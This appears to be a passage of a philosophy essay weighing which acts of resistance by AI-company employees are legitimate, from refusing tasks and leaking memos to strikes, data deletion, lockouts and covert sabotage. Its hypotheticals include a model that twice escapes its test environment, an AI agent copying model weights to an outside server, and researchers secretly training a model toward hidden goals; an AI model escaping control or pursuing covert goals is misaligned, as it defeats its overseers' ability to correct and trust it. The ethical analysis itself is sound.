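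An employee who tries milder means first gives managers a chance to fix the problem or show her that she is mistaken. But she could always send one more memo, so nobody can say when she has tried enough. Rawls's answer was that people may stop trying milder means once earlier attempts, including other people's, have shown that the majority won't change its position. Delmas uses similar reasoning to defend Snowden, who in her account never complained to his superiors. Thomas Drake, who worked at the same agency before him, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. Drake later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before the trial. A more serious fault in requiring milder means first is that this sets the order in which an employee may act but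 doesn't limit how far she may go. If her memos, letters and reports to regulators all failed, she would be free to destroy the model.

### Eight acts

The engineer in the table works in the United States. She has told her manager and the company's safety team that the next model is dangerous, and they disagree. She has not yet written to a regulator.

| Act | Lawful? | Open, with consequences accepted? | Affects only her own work? | Do accountable people still decide? | Proportionate, and can others undo it? | Milder means tried? |
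|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resigning publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company can replace her | Yes |
| Striking over company policy | Usually, but a British court might stop it | Yes | Yes | Only if the company can manage without the strikers | Mostly, but the lost time is gone | Yes |
| Reporting to a regulator | Yes, if she follows the rules for reports | Often not | Yes | Yes | Yes, because the regulator can drop the case | Yes |
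| Leaking a safety document | Usually a breach of contract | No | Yes | Usually | May be proportionate, but nobody can undo it | No |
| Secretly working slowly | Usually a breach of duty | No | Partly: colleagues plan around her false reports | No | Small harm, but the lost time is gone | No |
| Deleting research data | No | Not unless she confesses | No | No | Only if there is a backup | No |
| Locking managers out of a system | No | Possibly | No | No | Yes, if she soon lets them back in | No |

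Refusing a task and resigning publicly pass all six tests in ordinary cases, and deleting data fails nearly all of them. Reporting to a regulator has trouble only with the openness test, which seems to be flawed here. Openness matters because somebody has to be able to check an employee's claims. The regulator can do this by demanding the company's records, even if the employee's managers never learn her name.

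Whether people object to an employee secretly working slowly depends on what they think is wrong with resistance. Someone who cares mainly about the size of the harm may not mind a few lost weeks, but someone who cares about who decides will object, because the employee has chosen a slower pace while the managers think the project is running at full speed.

Adding up the answers in each row would be a poor way to rank the acts. Locking managers out is more likely to pass a test than deleting data is, because the engineer could do it openly and reverse it within the hour, but most people would find it more alarming. In the two hardest cases, the leak and the strike, the accountability test also conflicts with the tests of lawfulness and openness.

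### A leak that leaves the decision to the public

Suppose the model has twice broken out of its test environment, and managers have scheduled its release anyway. The engineer anonymously sends a journalist the two-page memo in which they approved the release, after removing the names of junior staff and the details of how the model escaped. The newspaper prints the memo, and directors, customers and legislators begin to argue about what should happen.

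She has broken her contract and acted in secret, but she has stopped nobody from working and has left the company to decide whether to release the model. Delmas relies on a similar difference to distinguish whistleblowers from traitors. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee argued that traitors and spies usurp power that belongs to the state. Delmas replies that whistleblowers challenge how officials use that power, including how officials decide what to keep secret, but don't take it for themselves.

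Delmas thinks a leak of state secrets should expose something the public ought to know. The leaker should also have tried lawful means first, unless they would be useless, and should take care to limit the harm, for example by choosing the recipient carefully and editing the documents. Delmas treats none of these three conditions as strictly necessary. She thinks Snowden limited the harm well by working with experienced journalists, and that Manning and WikiLeaks should have edited the diplomatic cables they released.

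If the same conditions apply to companies, the engineer meets some of them, because she has told the public something it ought to know and has limited the harm. But she hasn't written to California's attorney general, so she would have to show that doing so would be useless. That is plausible if the release is two days away, but if it is two months away, she should write first.

A critic can still object that the engineer has decided what the public gets to see. Perhaps the company fixed the fault after the second escape and then ran 200 tests without a third, and she left out the memo that reports this. When she keeps dangerous details out of the newspaper, she can keep out inconvenient ones too. If she had signed her name, people could have asked her what else she knew. The company can publish the omitted memo, so a misleading leak is easier to correct than lost data, but many readers will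 remember only the first story.

The philosopher Boot argues in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* that nobody has an individual right to leak classified material, and that the law should instead offer a justification defence, which would require the leaker to show that her particular disclosure was justified. If the law treated company secrets the same way, an engineer's sincere belief that the public ought to know would not be enough, and a court could look at what she had left out of her disclosure.

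Some leaks leave nothing for the public to decide. If an employee publishes a model's weights, nobody can then choose to keep them private. If she reveals rival companies' confidential draft agreement to slow AI development, the companies may abandon it before anyone has judged its merits. The result of the accountability test therefore depends on what is leaked.

### A strike that amounts to a veto

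Suppose instead that only 12 of the company's 500 researchers know how to run its largest training jobs. After petitioning the board without success, they announce that they will stop work until the company abandons its next model. In the most extreme case that Astral Codex Ten describes, two employee organisations force a pause on both their companies in much this way. The 12 damage nothing, hide nothing and withdraw only their own labour. The directors can refuse, but they still won't get their model.

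In the strikers' defence, forbidding the strike would mean that people who become very good at their work lose the freedom to stop doing it. The directors also chose to depend on so few people. If the company could train replacements in six months, the 12 strikers could delay the work by only six months.

But a six-month delay is long in this industry. If the 12 are wrong about the danger, patients may wait longer for treatments the model would have helped discover, and neither those patients nor the other 488 researchers chose the strikers to decide for them.

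Philosophers who allow coercion in protest often expect it to lead to talks. Martin Luther King wrote that direct action should create a crisis that would "inevitably open the door to negotiation", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lai similarly cites the political theorist Archon Fung on protesters who disrupt unresponsive institutions to force them to negotiate. So it makes sense to look at what strikers demand. If the 12 will return once outside evaluators have examined the model and the directors have received their report and voted, they are using their leverage to get a better decision from the people responsible for it. If they will return only when the company abandons the model, they have made the decision themselves.

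Strikers could abuse even the milder demand, for instance by insisting on evaluators who oppose all such models. But the demand is still a more useful test than whether the strike is open or lawful, because both strikes are open and lawful.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to leave unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. This meant that other people would make the company's later decisions too. The staff's defenders can say that three of the four directors agreed to go, and that a board cannot govern a company nobody will work for. Even so, if the limit of legitimate resistance depends on who makes the decisions, the letter came closer to it than a strike against a single model would.

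### Preventing a decision and making one

An engineer who deletes the data for a training run blocks one of her managers' decisions. They can restore a backup, start again or do something else, and she has no say in which. An engineer who locks them out of the release system controls the next decision too. Nobody can launch, repair or withdraw a model until she allows it, and she can set conditions for letting them back in. This makes the lockout a seizure of control, even if it does less damage than the deletion.

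A researcher can also take control by secretly changing what a model does. Suppose she trains it to refuse all military work, or to pursue goals she prefers to the company's. This looks like sabotage, because it spoils the product her managers asked for, but it also imposes her choices on every customer for as long as the company uses the model. During the argument about obstruction at OpenAI in March 2026, one critic condemned deliberately poor alignment work but made an exception for researchers who secretly aligned the model to a different goal to prevent a dystopia. That exception is harder to defend than the poor work, because the researchers would be choosing goals for everyone the model affects.

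Taking over a neglected task is much less serious than taking over a decision. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, the Chinese government failed to count the dead, so the artist Ai Weiwei compiled a list of the children who had died and published it on his blog. Delmas says this interfered with the state's allocation of power, but she doesn't think it was even presumptively wrong, because she assumes the Chinese state has little legitimacy. A tester who ran a skipped safety test without permission and gave the result to the directors would be doing something similar. She would have used the company's computers for a purpose it hadn't approved, but the directors would still make the decision, with more information than before.

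Prevention is harder to classify when it is done by a few people who have unique access and whom nobody can overrule. Suppose managers are choosing between releasing a model now, testing it for six more months and cancelling it. An engineer who blocks the immediate release leaves them two choices. If she would also block a release after six months, she has cancelled the model without giving an order. The difference between preventing and deciding shrinks with each option she is willing to block. A single obstacle that managers can get around within weeks is still obstruction. But if she is ready to block every release that falls short of her own standard, she is regulating the company's releases, and nobody can appeal against her decisions.

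Defenders of such an employee can point out that she can only keep things as they are. She can't start a war or launch a product, so her power is narrower than that of someone who controls the model. This difference matters less if her company is the only one that can prevent some other harm, such as an attack by a rival's model.

Organisations sometimes give one person a veto on purpose. By some accounts, a Soviet submarine didn't fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because one senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, withheld his consent. An AI company could require its head of safety to approve each release. Everyone would know who held that veto, and the directors could take it away. An engineer who controls the passwords might also be able to block a release, but nobody gave her that power and the directors may not know she has it.

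### Does a grave enough danger move the limit?

Government officials faced this question long before AI employees did. Shinar's *Dissenting from Within* (2013) describes officials' resistance as widespread and unavoidable, ranging from open defiance to quietly putting some tasks ahead of others. Rebecca Ingber, writing in the Iowa Law Review, contrasts people who fear a "deep state" that thwarts an elected president with people who welcome resistance as a check on a president whom Congress and the courts have failed to restrain. She thinks the second attitude leads people to rely on officials too much. The same could happen with AI, because legislators who expect engineers to stop a dangerous model in secret have less reason to create a regulator that could do it openly.

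Some people argue that an official's duties, and so the limits of legitimate resistance, depend on what is at stake. An article on the legal site Just Security distinguishes orders that officials must faithfully carry out from those they must actively thwart to preserve democratic institutions. It concedes that nobody can draw this line very precisely.

Lai's argument is more general and starts from the reasons for obeying the law. The philosopher Christopher Wellman, for example, thinks people should obey because a functioning state rescues everyone from the dangers of living without one. If that is the reason, it stops applying when obedience instead exposes people to great danger. Lai argues that such reasons can then justify covert or even violent acts, as well as civil ones, in a reasonably just society. The act must be necessary to address the problem effectively and proportionate to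 it, so a greater danger makes more acts permissible. An employee whose only obligation comes from a contract might seem to have an even easier case.

Some employees fear a danger from AI so large that almost anything would be proportionate to it. Suppose an engineer thinks that sabotage has one chance in 10,000 of saving all eight billion people alive. She can calculate that it would save 800,000 lives on average, which no harm to a company could outweigh. A colleague who fears delay can make the same kind of calculation. About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If he believes that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, he may conclude that 500,000 people die for each month that safety testing delays it, and secretly disable the tests. If only the size of the stakes matters, both acts of sabotage are justified.

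Similar disputes arose over nuclear weapons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought anti-nuclear protesters were not justified in breaking the law so far as they relied on judgements of policy rather than basic principles of political morality. Robert Goodin replied that the distinction between justice and policy is flimsy, and that protesters should pursue the common good, including on international questions. Dworkin's view would rule out most disobedience over loss of control of AI, since that dispute is largely about what will happen and which policy is safest. Goodin's reply allows for such disobedience, but it doesn't help decide which of two employees with opposite predictions may act.

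A stricter account of what officials may do comes from Nou, in *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019). Her ideal is a "reciprocal hierarchy", in which political appointees give the orders but have to consult the expertise of career staff. Michael Herz sets out her conditions for openly defying an order in a review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship:

- the hierarchy has stopped being reciprocal, because the staff's expertise no longer reaches the top;
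- the official has tried every internal remedy that isn't futile;
- she keeps to matters she is expert in and follows the norms of her profession;
- she accepts the legal consequences;
- the order clearly violates a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality.

Even so, Nou thinks such disobedience is usually hard to justify in practice. Herz objected that she asks how clear the violation is but not how important it is, and suggested that disobedience should also be proportionate to its justification.

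In AI, the most important dangers tend to be the least clear. Nothing could matter more than human extinction, but whether a particular model brings it closer is far from clear. If clarity counts, an engineer who predicts a catastrophe in 2029 can't defy her managers on the strength of that prediction alone. A tester whose manager tells her to record a failed safety test as passed has a much better case, even if the test concerned a smaller danger, because the order plainly violates scientific integrity and the matter is within her expertise. She may also be more faithful to her job by disobeying. Philosophers who write about officials call this a rule departure, in which breaking a particular duty serves the purpose of the office better than performing it.

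A Civitas Institute commentary opposing resistance from within warns officials that thinking an order unethical doesn't entitle them to subvert it and keep their jobs. This is hard to dispute as a statement about employment, and even the tester who refuses to falsify a result might be fired. The commentary treats whether the law should work this way as a separate question.

The case for moving the limit is much stronger in an emergency whose facts others can soon check. Suppose an engineer sees an AI agent copying the company's model weights to an outside server at night. Her manager doesn't answer his phone and she has no authority to intervene. She locks every account, including his, and keeps calling until someone can take over. She has seized a system by the definition used here, but few people would blame her, because others can tell from the logs by morning whether she was right, and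 she is trying to give up control as fast as she can. An engineer who locks the same accounts because she expects next year's model to escape has a weaker case, because others can't soon check her prediction and she is overriding managers who are able to act but whose decisions she thinks are dangerous.

Legislators can forbid an act and let a court excuse people who turn out to have had good reason for it, so the rules don't have to list every such emergency in advance. Delmas proposes this for people who leak state secrets, with a defence based on the public's right to know and guidelines for lenient sentences. Under a similar arrangement for AI companies, the engineer on the night shift could support a defence with the logs, while the engineer who feared next year's model could offer only her prediction.
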